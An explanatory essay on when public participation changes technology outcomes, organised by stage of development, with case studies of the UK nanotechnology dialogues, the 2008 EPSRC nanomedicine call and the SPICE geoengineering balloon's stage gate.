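# When Public Participation Changes Technology: Evidence by Stage of Development, and What It Says About AI

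## The stages of a technology and what counts as changing its outcome

Public participation in technology is the involvement of lay people and affected groups in decisions about which technologies a society develops, allows and uses. Sometimes a ministry, research council or company invites people to take part through a panel, consultation or vote. Researchers call these organised forms participatory technology assessment, in which lay people or affected groups help judge a technology and advise those who decide on it. The rest of public participation is uninvited and includes protests, boycotts, strikes and lawsuits. *Open Engagement* (Marris and Rose, 2010) recounts how Europe has experimented fairly widely with participatory technology assessment since the early 1990s. The subjects have included genetically modified (GM) crops and nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale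 of atoms and molecules.

People disagree about whether public participation changes technology and when it is most likely to do so. Advocates of early participation argue that a public consulted at the end can only accept or refuse what others have already built. Sceptics reply that there is little to discuss at the beginning because nobody knows where the research will lead. Wehling (2012), in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, argues that independent civic action often has more significant effects than official panels do. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people count different things as an effect.

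### Five stages

The public can first take part in a technology's development when governments, research councils and firms decide which fields of research to fund and which problems that research should solve. For example, the OECD's *Engaging Citizens in Innovation Policy* (2023) describes Colombia's Ideas for Change programme, which relies on citizens to identify social and environmental problems that need technical solutions in vulnerable communities.

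During research and design, which some writers call the midstream stage, scientists have a direction but can still adjust their methods. At Colmar in Alsace, researchers at France's national agricultural research institute wanted to plant GM grapevine rootstocks outdoors to study a viral disease. *“Interactive Technology Assessment” and Beyond* (Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson 2010) describes how a local monitoring committee worked on the trial for seven years and led the researchers to redesign the experiment.

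When parliaments and ministries write laws, they set rules for whole classes of products or activities. In France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, 150 people developed measures to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and the government and parliament could then adopt, amend or drop the proposals.

A regulator or a minister usually decides whether a particular product can be sold or used. Britain held a national debate called *GM Nation?* in 2003, before the government had decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially.

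After a technology is released, companies decide whether to keep selling it, customers decide whether to keep buying it, and authorities can withdraw permission. *Moving engagement "upstream"?* (Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, 2007) recounts a protest at this stage. By 2005 the clothing chain Eddie Bauer was selling stain-resistant trousers made with nanotechnology, and activists in Chicago undressed in a shop window to show warnings painted on their bodies.

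Few technologies pass through these stages in order. A nanoscientist interviewed for Rodemeyer, Sarewitz and Wilsdon's *The Future of Technology Assessment* (2005) described science that is in the laboratory one week and more or less in the shops the next. Nano-trousers were on sale while governments were still choosing which nanotechnology to fund. A stage is therefore a kind of decision, and one technology can face several at once. The OECD advises that public input can be useful at any stage, provided it arrives in time for an upcoming decision.

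### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known reason to expect timing to matter comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote, in a line that Marris and Rose quote, that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," because early in a technology's life people do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is part of the economy and daily life, and changing it is slow and expensive.

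Lock-in, which Collingridge called entrenchment, makes a technology hard to change. Investments, habits and other technologies come to depend on it, until changing it means changing them too. This can happen without anyone intending it. For example, energy planners who fear a shortage build extra capacity, consumers get used to plentiful supply, and demand rises, which seems to prove the planners right. Collingridge called this the hedging circle, as *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains.

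The dilemma rests on three questionable assumptions, about time, knowledge and power, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) argue in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*. Collingridge assumed distinct early and late phases in a technology's development, though he was not very specific about where either begins. He treated useful knowledge as the prediction of consequences, and control as something that outsiders such as politicians exert on research. Liebert and Schmidt reply that researchers steer technology from the inside, and that much modern science has declared purposes, which people can debate long before anyone can foresee the results.

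Asbestos also fits the dilemma poorly, but for a different reason. Observers documented the hazards of working with it as early as 1898, but the European Union banned it only about a hundred years later. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004) cites this history in favour of precaution. Some of the delay was due to ignorance, because the evidence built up gradually, but much of it was plainly a failure to act on what people already knew.

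Collingridge advised societies to prefer options that are easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. That meant choosing technologies with small units, low fixed costs and mistakes that show up quickly, and keeping several alternatives available. Nuclear power was one of his examples of a technology that is hard to correct, because of its long lead times, large plants and specialised infrastructure. His advice makes it easier for a panel of lay people to contribute, because they can ask how hard a technology would be to abandon without having to predict what it will do. But Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge never explained how to determine who counts as affected, or how those people could influence decisions against stronger interests.

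### The case for going upstream

*See-through Science*, a pamphlet by James Wilsdon and Rebecca Willis for the London think tank Demos, tries to fill that gap for the early stages. It popularised upstream engagement in the sense of involving the public while research directions are still open, before products or fixed positions exist. Wilsdon and Willis wrote it after a decade of British rows over mad cow disease and GM food. By their account, scientists first tried to educate the public, on the theory that opposition came from ignorance (critics call this the deficit model), and officials shifted towards dialogue around 2000.

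Wilsdon and Willis argue that dialogue came too late and covered too little. By the time of *GM Nation?*, companies and institutions had made commitments that a debate was not going to undo. Organisers also tended to confine discussion to risk. Research at Lancaster University had found that officials ask what the risks are, while members of the public also ask who will take charge when something unexpected happens and whether they can trust those people. Wilsdon and Willis want such questions raised early, along with "Why this technology? Why not another?" Their argument rests on the claim that people mostly have no view on a technology until something obliges them to form one, so public views and the technology could develop together.

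They offer little evidence for their argument about timing. They contrast GM crops with human embryology and genetics, where British public deliberation began in the 1980s and kept pace with the science, and which is widely thought to have gone better. But this compares the reputations of two technologies that differ in many other ways. They also describe an early exercise that failed to influence policy. In 1994, years before the GM controversy peaked, the Science Museum and a research council held a consensus conference on plant biotechnology in front of more than 300 people. There was no mechanism for its conclusions to affect policy, and one commentator they quote placed it in "a political cul-de-sac".

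Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon studied early public engagement in nanotechnology, the usual example. They interviewed 24 people involved in nanotechnology or science communication after Britain's science and engineering academies published a joint report on the technology in 2004. (Pidgeon had sat on the inquiry.) Most supported early engagement, but for conflicting reasons. Some wanted the public to shape research, while others wanted scientists to "get in first" and shape public opinion. Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon saw a danger of a new deficit model, in which officials who once blamed objections on a lack of knowledge would now blame them on a lack of engagement.

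When few people have heard of a technology, the views they express can also depend on how they are asked. The academies' survey found fairly positive views among people who could define nanotechnology, while their workshops, where people had time to discuss it, brought out worries about long-term risks and control. Marris and Rose add that the knowledge gained from such dialogues often seems to be used to ward off controversy, without giving the public any part in decisions about research.

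Wilsdon's essay in *The Future of Technology Assessment* concedes some of this. It says upstream engagement should begin a continuing process rather than serve as a one-off fix, and that using it to predict risks earlier misses the point. Wilsdon is less sympathetic to Lord Taverne, a British peer who objected that science is not a democratic activity and that nobody settles by referendum whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The dispute is over the purposes and funding of research, which funders already decide on grounds other than scientific truth. Nobody had proposed voting on findings.

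### Forms of participation

A consensus conference is a panel of about 15 lay people who question experts in public and write a joint report. The panel chooses its own questions, which gives it more freedom than most formats allow.

Citizens' assemblies are larger, often with 40 to 150 people chosen by lot. Members learn about an issue, deliberate over several sessions and make recommendations. Climate Assembly UK had 108 members in 2020. The OECD's outline of a good process calls for the public authority to respond to every recommendation and give its reasons, but the authority can still reject any of them.

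An open consultation invites anyone to comment, normally on a proposal or set of questions that officials have already drafted. Respondents select themselves. In the open parts of *GM Nation?*, many participants already held firm views when they arrived.

In a referendum, the whole electorate chooses between fixed options. Where the law makes the result binding, the vote decides the matter. Theorists of deliberative democracy object that a referendum treats people's views as already formed, when those views depend on how people encounter the issue.

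Protesters don't need an invitation, so they can choose the target, the timing and the question themselves. They can also put direct pressure on a company or a government, but no one is obliged to reply to them.

### Three things that get called impact

Reports on public participation often use "impact" to describe modest effects, such as participants learning something. Mohammed Alyas, a taxi driver from Halifax in northern England, sat on a citizens' jury about nanotechnology in 2005 and recalled that "nano" had meant nothing to him at first. By the end, he and his fellow jurors were recommending better labelling and safety testing of nanoparticles. The jurors benefited from this, but it did not in itself change the technology.

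A decision-maker may also have cited the result, but citing it can commit them to little, as the British government's reply to the academies' 2004 report suggests. The academies had recommended that training for researchers in advanced technologies include ethics and social implications. According to Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon, the government supported this in principle and then suggested that suitable mechanisms already existed. A count of endorsements would still include this reply as a success.

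In the strictest sense, participation changed an outcome if the decision differed from what it would otherwise have been. Evaluators can't observe that alternative, so they compare the decision with the nearest substitute, such as a draft from before the exercise or a similar country that held none. For the Colmar vineyard, the substitute is the scientists' initial design, from which the trial departed. However, the account is the scientists' own, and local hostility might have forced some change without any committee.

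We use separate terms for these meanings. Uptake means that a decision-maker adopts what participants recommended, even if they would have done so anyway. Leverage is how much public input changes what is finally built, allowed or used, compared with what would have happened without it. If a minister adopts a panel's advice because it matches an existing plan, there is uptake but no leverage. There can also be leverage without uptake, as when a company drops a product because it expects public opposition, even though no panel recommended anything.

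An organiser's motive determines which of these it cares about. Wilsdon and Willis distinguish three reasons for holding an exercise: it is right in a democracy, it serves the organiser's interests (such as gaining trust or a smoother launch), or it should lead to better decisions. Only the last requires leverage. A commissioning body, the organisation that sets up an exercise and receives its results, may be content with good publicity.

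### A simple accounting

Leverage depends on four things, and multiplying them gives a rough expected effect:

effect = reach × alteration × share × survival

Reach is the chance that the input gets to someone who has the power to make a decision and has not yet, in practice, made it. Alteration is the chance that input which gets that far changes the decision. Share is the fraction of the final outcome that the decision settles. Survival is the chance that the change lasts through the later stages. Because the factors multiply, the overall effect is near zero if any one of them is. The 1994 conference failed on reach, regardless of the quality of its report.

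Suppose one panel advises on a new research programme and another advises on whether to permit the sale of the finished product.

| Factor | Early input: research programme | Late input: permission to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Alteration | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Survival | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Effect | 0.012 | 0.0216 |

The early panel considers a more open question, and the answer settles more of the outcome. But the panel has no firm link to the funder, and later managers can undo its work. The late panel advises a minister who has a definite decision to take and strong reasons to say yes, but a refusal is unlikely to be reversed afterwards. On these figures, the late input has nearly twice the effect.

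That ranking is easily reversed. If the funder writes the early panel's conditions into its grants, so that survival rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the early effect becomes 0.03, which is larger than the late one. The two effects are equal when survival is 0.36. The ranking also reverses if the early panel is unchanged but the minister had privately decided before the late panel met. Reach then falls from 0.8 to 0.3, and the late effect drops to about 0.008. Timing alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, because it moves the four factors in different directions.

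The accounting leaves out whether a change is good. An early panel may redirect a whole programme, and the early ignorance Collingridge describes does little to reduce that effect. It does make the panel more likely to push the programme in a direction its members would later regret. The accounting also treats each input as a single event. If the public is involved again at later stages, as Wilsdon proposes, an early change will have defenders when somebody tries to reverse it, so it should be more likely to survive. Survival is also the hardest of the four to observe, and it cannot be observed at all in an evaluation written in the year of the exercise.

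## Choosing what research to fund: the nanotechnology dialogues

Nanotechnology became the test of upstream engagement largely because of its timing. The disputes over mad cow disease and GM food were still recent in 2002, when the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation known for campaigning against agricultural biotechnology, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles. Prince Charles also raised concerns, and in 2003 the UK government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out a joint study, which they published in 2004.

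According to *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), the academies thought an early debate was still possible because the technology's direction was not fixed, its social and ethical effects were uncertain, and public attitudes had not settled. The academies wanted people to discuss which directions were desirable and who should benefit from publicly funded research. Ministers agreed, but they also gave dialogue a different aim when they wrote that it would be "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies".

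Richard Jones, a physicist then at Sheffield who advised the main British funder of nanotechnology, noticed the same ambiguity in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience* (2011). He thought that many people who called for engagement did so because they feared a repeat of the GM dispute. He also argued that nanotechnology was a label that politics, business and popular culture had put on many older fields, such as colloid chemistry and precision engineering. This made it an awkward subject for a panel, since the discussion could range from sunscreen to robot surgeons in the bloodstream.

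### The healthcare dialogue of 2008

In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) planned a "Grand Challenge", a large programme aimed at a social need, on nanotechnology for healthcare. The subject was too broad for the budget, so the council had to choose one or two topics to fund. Months before the council chose, Jones wrote in *Grand challenges for UK nanotechnology*, on his blog Soft Machines, that it would commission public input into the choice. The public exercise was therefore tied to a specific decision from the start.

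Jones later described the process in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, also on Soft Machines. The council first consulted academics, clinicians and the pharmaceutical industry, and held an open meeting for researchers and potential users. These consultations produced six candidate topics. In spring 2008 a research company, BMRB, took the topics to 88 lay people, 22 each in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. Each group met for two workshops. Participants questioned scientists and social scientists and read material approved by an expert steering committee. Council staff also attended, which many participants took as a sign that the council was serious.

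Jones gave the public's order of preference in *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008). The table sets it beside the council's choice.

| Candidate topic | Public view | In the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and early diagnosis of disease | Ranked first, because early information lets people change how they live | Yes |
| Targeted delivery of drugs | Ranked second, because it promised fewer side effects | Yes |
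| Surfaces that control germs | Lower priority | No |
| Materials that help the body regenerate | Lower priority | No |
| Discovery of new drugs | Lower priority, partly because drug companies would gain | No |
| "Theranostics", devices that diagnose and treat automatically | Strongest misgivings, because they take control away from the patient | No |

The workshops were one input to the choice. A Strategic Advisory Team of about a dozen experts from universities and industry weighed the public's views with the other consultations and recommended the two topics that the public had rated highest. *Special deliveries get smaller* (Corbyn, 2008) reported that in the call that followed in June, the council offered £15 million for eight to ten three-year projects and earmarked about another £15 million for the two to four most promising. The council also asked applicants to think about how they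 would work with the public on ethical and social issues.

### Did the public stop a line of research?

In August the trade paper Times Higher Education reported that it had. Corbyn (2008), in *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*, wrote that the council had declined to fund certain research largely because of public objections, in what was thought to be the first case of its kind. Jones told her that scientists had been "really excited" by theranostics and that the public had resisted it. He added that academics, industry and doctors had also been consulted, and that he knew of no other public consultation that had tangibly determined funding. (A Danish consensus conference in 1987 had in fact already affected research funding.)

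Blackwell, the council's senior manager for nanotechnology, objected in a letter to the paper that the council had closed no avenue of study. Blackwell wrote that it had set priorities for one call, using the dialogue as one input, and still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology within its remit. In the comments under his own post, *What the public think about nanomedicine*, Jones called the headline "quite the opposite of the truth", because the public had strongly supported the research and the amount of money in the call had not changed. The paper's editor answered that the article made clear it was about a single programme.

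The council was right about scope, because a team working on theranostics lost one source of money but could still apply for an ordinary grant. This doesn't tell us whether the public changed the call itself, and the evidence on that question is weaker than either side implied.

If the advisers had chosen two of the six topics at random, they would have matched the public's top two only one time in fifteen, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck. But they might have chosen the same two without the dialogue, because both were already popular with researchers around the world, and doctors could easily have preferred them for the same reasons as the public. The best check would be the advisers' own ranking from before the workshops, which Jones doesn't give. He does say that the public gave the council "something to think about which was not obvious", which fits theranostics much better than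 diagnosis. The dialogue probably had some influence over what the call left out, and less over what it included.

Jones is also not a neutral source, because he advised the council and sat on the dialogue's steering committee. The fullest later assessment, by Doubleday and Teubner (2012) in *Public Dialogue Review*, calls for the same caution, since Doubleday had been involved in the dialogue too. They compared six dialogues that British research councils had commissioned, and judged that two, including this one, had shaped a specific call for proposals. Council staff told evaluators that the ranking was useful but that the reasoning behind it was more so. This is plausible, because a reason such as "people want control over their own health" can still guide the design of a project after the call is written, when the ranking has no further use.

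The council tried to use the reasons in this way. Blackwell promised that applicants and reviewers would receive an account of participants' hopes and concerns. Jack Stilgoe, then a researcher at Demos, told Corbyn that the test would come later, "when we see how different the research projects actually look". The money seems to have been awarded roughly as planned. Wilkins (2011) counted ten EPSRC grants in nanomedicine in 2008, worth £16.2 million, although this count isn't tied to the call. It also doesn't show whether the projects differed from what scientists would have proposed anyway.

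On the previous section's measures, the dialogue was almost certain to reach the funding decision, because the council had built it into its timetable. It plausibly altered that decision, at least for theranostics. The share of research affected was small, since the call was £15 million of a £50 million programme and covered only part of the council's nanotechnology work. It is unknown whether any change survived.

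Doubleday and Teubner concluded that the relevant decision-makers had been involved in some way in every dialogue that had a positive impact, and they called this involvement a necessary condition. However, they credited all six of their dialogues with some impact, so they had no failures to compare. The other nanotechnology exercises of the period provide some of the missing comparisons.

### Exercises with no decision waiting

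**Nanojury UK**, whose jurors included the taxi driver Mohammed Alyas, met in Halifax in the summer of 2005. Cambridge University's nanoscience centre, Greenpeace, the Guardian newspaper and a research centre at Newcastle University organised it, at a cash cost of about £45,000. The sixteen jurors spent the first half of the process on a subject they chose themselves, which was young people, exclusion and crime in their area. They then spent ten evenings on nanotechnology and heard six witnesses.

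Besides labelling and safety testing, the jurors unanimously recommended more openness about public spending on nanotechnology, and they wanted that spending to go towards long-term problems in health and the environment. In September three jurors attended a launch in London with policy-makers, scientists and journalists in the audience. Nobody in the audience had agreed to act on the recommendations or respond to them, and the organisers had no programme of their own to change. A funder could also accept the advice to spend public money on health without doing anything differently. EPSRC's participants could be more useful because they were asked which health research to fund.

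**The Nanodialogues** of 2006 and 2007 were better connected to organisations that might use their results. Demos and Lancaster University ran four experiments for about £210,000, mostly from a government scheme, and paired each with one such organisation.

The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England and Wales, was the partner for the best-documented dialogue. Thirteen people from East London met on three Saturdays to discuss using nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. They made twelve recommendations, which four of the participants took to the environment ministry, Defra. *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology and the environment* (Irving, Bone and colleagues, 2006) includes an official reply to each recommendation.

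Very few public panels get a point-by-point answer, but this one did. The panel asked for a group of specialists and lay people to oversee nanotechnology, and officials replied that Defra already had a stakeholder forum. It asked that companies be obliged to publish their test results, and officials replied that they couldn't force industry to disclose confidential information. It urged caution about releasing nanoparticles, which was already the agency's position and had been the academies' advice since 2004. Irving and colleagues, most of whom worked for the agency, wrote that the panel's evidence "adds weight to the existing government position".

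Participedia, an online database of participation exercises, gives the panel much more credit in its case study *Nanodialogues Public Engagement on Nanotechnology (UK)*. The case study reports that the agency changed how it regulated nanoparticles because of the panel, but the agency's own account doesn't support this. The agency did take real but modest steps, promising to brief its field staff and to encourage a reporting system so that nobody would approve a clean-up with nanoparticles without weighing the risks. Most of the rest of its response took up the panel's ideas without changing its decisions. The discrepancy between the two accounts is a good reason to distrust short summaries of impact.

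EPSRC and a sister council that funds biology were partners in the second experiment. They met with two groups, one of mothers with school-age children and one of young professionals interested in technology. Participedia records that the results fed into an EPSRC "Ideas Factory" in 2007, which considered priorities for £1.5 million of research. That makes this experiment a partial exception, because it ended in a small decision. It may also have mattered indirectly, by giving EPSRC staff some practice before the council commissioned the healthcare dialogue the following year.

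In Zimbabwe, the charity Practical Action brought together six community representatives and seven water scientists for three days to discuss whether nanotechnology could help villages get clean water. They addressed their recommendations to scientists, government and charities in general. Unilever took part in the fourth experiment, in which 28 members of the public discussed hair products, oral care and food with ten scientists. The experiment was meant to test whether upstream engagement could work inside a company. According to Participedia, the partners used the results in developing their own policies, but it names no product or research project that Unilever changed.

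**The US National Citizens' Technology Forum** was the most elaborate of these exercises. In March 2008 a centre at Arizona State University, funded by the National Science Foundation, recruited 74 people at six sites across the country to discuss using nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, for example by improving memory or extending life. Participants read a 61-page briefing, met locally for two weekends, and held nine two-hour online sessions with the other sites (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008). Each received $500.

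All six sites of the National Citizens' Technology Forum wanted stronger regulation, and five wanted money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people. This was advice about research priorities, and Congress had provided for public input in the law behind the national nanotechnology programme. But the forum was a university research project, and no official body had agreed to receive its reports. According to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, recruiters told participants that the aim was to produce recommendations for policy makers, but the forum had no formal or direct link to policy makers' decisions. The forum did produce good data on how people's opinions change when they deliberate, and its main users were researchers.

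**The French national debate** achieved little, even though seven government ministries commissioned it. The independent National Commission for Public Debate ran it from October 2009 to February 2010 and planned 17 public meetings around the country on the general options for developing and regulating nanotechnology.

The most determined opposition came from Pièces et Main d'œuvre, an activist group in Grenoble. The city had built Minatec, a large nanotechnology research complex, without first holding a public debate, and the group saw the national debate as more of the same. In *Révélations : le véritable bilan de la CNDP-Nanos en exclusivité*, it called the debate a campaign to win public acceptance and argued that the time for debating had passed. Protesters disrupted several meetings, and Chemistry World's *Protestors have caused the public to be banned from nanotechnology debates* reported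 that organisers eventually excluded the public. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le gouvernement s'engage* reported that 3,216 people attended, compared with the 10,000 to 15,000 organisers had hoped for, and that fewer than ten meetings allowed a real exchange.

The ministries responded by promising more research on toxicity, a public information website and a decree requiring companies to declare their nanomaterials, with almost no new money outside existing research funds. The declaration duty was the most concrete of these, but it is hard to credit to the debate because ministers had largely chosen the policy before consulting the public. In a written answer to a deputy in August 2010 (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 79816*), the government described the duty as already contained in its two recent environment laws, the first of which had also promised the debate.

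The protesters stopped meetings but not research. France Nature Environnement, a federation that had asked for a partial moratorium in 2006, still welcomed the debate for bringing information to ordinary people, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Espoirs et malheurs de la démocratie sanitaire*.

The French case suggests that it isn't enough for public input to reach people with the authority to act on it. The ministries had far more power than EPSRC's nanotechnology team, but their question was so general that they could carry on after almost any answer.

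### Objections to asking early

Participants in an upstream exercise have to judge applications that don't exist yet. Jones concedes that science is harder to explain the further it is from use, and that the experts themselves disagree about where it will lead. Doubleday and Teubner found limits even when participants had specific options to consider. In one exercise on environmental research, some members said that ranking types of research was too hard, and lay people generally don't know the trade-offs that a funder faces.

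Participants can still make useful judgements without forecasting how a technology will develop. Those in the healthcare dialogue didn't need to know whether theranostic devices would work to say that they wouldn't want a gadget in charge of their treatment. The East London panel began knowing almost nothing about the subject, but came to worry about the same uncertainties as scientists did at the time. But Doubleday and Teubner found that eight themes recurred across the six dialogues, including fair distribution of benefits, a focus on social need and suspicion of business setting the agenda. If funders can largely predict what people will say, they may not need to ask each time. Doubleday and Teubner partly accept this, and suggest that councils start from the eight themes and then decide whether a dialogue would add anything.

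A second worry is the organiser's power over the question. Academics, doctors and industry drew up EPSRC's list of six, all of them nanotechnology. Nobody offered participants the option of spending £15 million on nurses, or on prevention without new devices. Doubleday and Teubner acknowledge that the dialogues mostly asked people to react to research-intensive solutions, and that this partly explains why the answers were so alike.

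How participants are recruited can also affect the result. Gavelin and colleagues compared several British projects and found more support for nanotechnology in Small Talk, a series of public events whose audiences mostly came because they were interested. Participants were somewhat more sceptical in projects that paid people to attend without telling them the subject.

Organisers can give up some control. Nanojury UK had an oversight panel with members from different camps, and the Environment Agency gave its panel no set question and required no verdict. But the more freedom participants had, the less their conclusions matched any decision officials were about to make. EPSRC's dialogue was the most tightly framed of the British exercises, and it has the best claim to have changed something. It involved the public only in choosing from a list of options. Organisers who want both openness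 and influence probably have to involve the public in drawing up the list as well.

Some scientists and officials also fear that early debate creates opposition that would not otherwise exist, and that this opposition then hardens. The American forum offers some support for the first fear. Before deliberating, 82% of participants were at least somewhat certain that the benefits of enhancement would exceed the risks, and afterwards 66% were. Support for public funding of the research also fell, though it stayed strong. Hamlett and colleagues measured these changes at the end of the forum, so their figures can't show whether the doubts lasted.

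The British evidence suggests that early debate doesn't harden positions. The healthcare participants wanted the research to go ahead and worried that too much caution would make the field stagnate. Positions in France were hard, but activists had been fighting Minatec for years before the national debate began, and they resented that officials had decided first and consulted later. The French case therefore seems to support earlier engagement more than it counts against it. But nobody compared similar places that did and didn't hold an early debate, which would settle the matter.

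Other critics object on principle. Jones lists scientists who regard public involvement as an attack on their independence, politicians who think a minister should answer to Parliament and not to a small panel, and free-market purists who believe that customers already express the public's view. The first two objections have less force against an advisory exercise like EPSRC's, where experts kept the final say. Participants in the British dialogues didn't generally expect to take part in decisions, and mainly wanted funding to be more open. The market argument fails because customers can only choose among things that somebody has already paid to develop.

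Cost is the most practical complaint. Jones told Corbyn that the healthcare exercise had been expensive and slow, and that EPSRC would not repeat it for every funding decision. Among the dialogues for which Doubleday and Teubner give a budget, the most expensive cost £334,000, which would be about 2% of a £15 million call. That seems affordable when the funder still has a real choice to make, but poor value when the results will go to people who have no decision to make.

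## Adjusting research while it is under way: field trials, laboratories and clinical trials

After a grant starts, researchers can still change a method, drop an experiment or recruit different patients, much as an AI developer can take public input while training a model. The people who can make these changes are easier to find than those who set the direction of a whole field, since they are usually the project's team, its funder or a regulator. But they need a reason to listen to the public. Some funders have given researchers a reason by withholding money, and some patients have done so by withholding their cooperation.

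### Stage gates and the SPICE balloon

A stage gate is a checkpoint between two phases of a project. The funder sets conditions in advance, and the next phase may go ahead only if a panel finds that the project meets them. Spending normally rises with each phase, so each gate comes just before the project gets harder to stop. Manufacturers have long used gates to weed out weak products. For a contested technology, a gate also eases Collingridge's dilemma, because the panel only has to judge the next step, not predict where the technology will end up.

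British research councils tried this with SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which ran from 2010 to 2013. Several universities and the engineering company Marshall Aerospace studied whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, as particles from large volcanic eruptions do. EPSRC, the council behind the 2008 healthcare dialogue, provided the main grant of £1.6 million.

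Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers, but the team also planned an outdoor test. They would fly a helium balloon one kilometre above an air base in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up a hose to it. They wanted to see how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, because a working system would need a pipe 20 kilometres long. Nobody involved thought the test was dangerous, but it would have been Britain's first field test of a technology for geoengineering, the deliberate large-scale alteration of the climate.

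The councils withheld the money for the balloon until a panel had reviewed the plan. The panel met in June 2011. Macnaghten (2023), who chaired it, lists its members in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a person from civil society and two social scientists, and also gives its verdicts on the five conditions.

| Condition | Verdict | Work still to do |
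|---|---|---|
| The test is safe and the team has its main risks under control | Passed | None |
| The test complies with regulations | Passed | None |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending further work | A communication plan for people living near the site |
| The team has described possible future uses and effects, and has a way to review them | Passed, pending further work | A continuing review of risks, ethics and social questions |
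| The team has ways to learn what the public and interested groups think | Passed, pending further work | Consultation with interested groups, since a public dialogue had already taken place |

Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013) describe that dialogue in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*. They held workshops in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, each lasting a day and a half, with 32 participants in all. Recruiters told participants only that the subject was how society might respond to climate change. On the first day participants discussed geoengineering in general. On the second they learned about the balloon, drew up their own questions and put them to a SPICE engineer.

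Almost all of them were willing to let the test go ahead if it was safe and the team was open about it, but very few were comfortable with putting particles into the stratosphere. They thought it would treat the symptom without addressing emissions, and they doubted that governments which couldn't agree on climate policy would agree on this. Some also questioned the order of the research, and one participant thought the team could be wasting money on a delivery system before anyone knew whether the technique worked.

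The dialogue influenced the panel, mostly through the participants' worries. The panel told the SPICE team to take the findings into account when it wrote its plan for local communities. It also demanded a continuing review, partly because participants had kept asking what would happen after the test. Pidgeon and colleagues thought these concerns had been more useful to the panel than the limited endorsement.

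A different method might have produced a less favourable answer. For *Living the Global Social Experiment*, Macnaghten and Szerszynski ran seven focus groups of eight people in December 2011. They included no geoengineering expert, because earlier research suggested that lay people defer to experts' way of seeing an issue. They also showed participants campaigners' arguments and the military history of weather modification. These groups were much more sceptical, and doubted that democracies could govern such a technology. However, they mainly discussed solar geoengineering as a whole, which had also worried Pidgeon's participants. People could accept the balloon as a wind test and still object to it as a first step towards spraying the stratosphere.

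### Why the balloon never flew

The team announced the test in September 2011 and planned to fly in mid-October. The ETC Group, which had called for the nanotechnology moratorium in 2002, organised a letter of protest to the climate minister, Chris Huhne, and Friends of the Earth signed it. The signatories argued that the test went against a decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity and would damage Britain's standing in climate negotiations. The test was soon on hold. According to Geoengineering Monitor's *SPICE put on ice* (2011), ETC credited its letter for the pause, while Matthew Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, credited the independent panel.

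The timing supports Watson, because the panel had asked for consultation with interested groups three months before the letter. The government also turned down a call from campaigners to suspend the project, according to a report that Watson linked to on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011). But the campaigners probably lengthened the delay, because the team could have treated the missing consultation as a formality before the letter, but afterwards had to deal with well-known organisations that objected to the whole idea.

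Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported the postponement, but the team cancelled the test that spring. Watson gave three reasons in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. First, no international rules covered such experiments, and Watson personally thought the test "somewhat premature". Second, there was a dispute over a patent. Third, resolving both problems would take so long that the results could not feed into the rest of the project before it ended, so another postponement would amount to cancellation.

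The patent application covered equipment for carrying particles into the stratosphere by balloon or airship. Cressey's *Canceled* named the applicants as Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the SPICE team, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the workshop where SPICE won its funding. They had applied before the project was proposed, but Watson said the team learned the details only a year into the work. Davidson said EPSRC had known of a possible patent, and Hunt said any income would go to charities. Cressey found no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly. Still, members of SPICE had agreed not to profit from its results, and the research councils began an external investigation.

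People close to the project disagree about which cause was decisive. Pidgeon and colleagues mainly blame the patent. Hunt said EPSRC had never given the go-ahead and the team had "had enough of waiting", though he was one of the patent applicants and so had a reason to play down the patent's role. Peter Cox, the climate scientist who had directed the funding workshop, thought the uncleared gate alone justified postponing.

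The gate probably mattered most, because the test could not go ahead without approval. The balloon was due to fly about a year into the project, at roughly the time the team learned about the patent. Without the gate, it would probably have flown before the dispute developed. The gate caused the delay, the campaigners probably prolonged it, and the patent gave the team a strong reason to stop trying. The 32 members of the public had no part in the cancellation, since they had been willing to let the test go ahead.

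Little else in SPICE changed. The modelling and laboratory work continued, and Hunt's group flew kites to study how wind affects a long string. John Shepherd, who had chaired the Royal Society's 2009 report on geoengineering, called the balloon an optional extra.

### The 2026 dialogue

Britain's research councils returned to the subject in 2025, when the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) put £10.5 million into four projects on solar radiation modification, the current name for ways of reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. It commissioned a public dialogue at the same time. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports that 52 people from across the UK spent more than 17 hours on the subject that autumn, in four workshops and online, and heard from 19 specialists.

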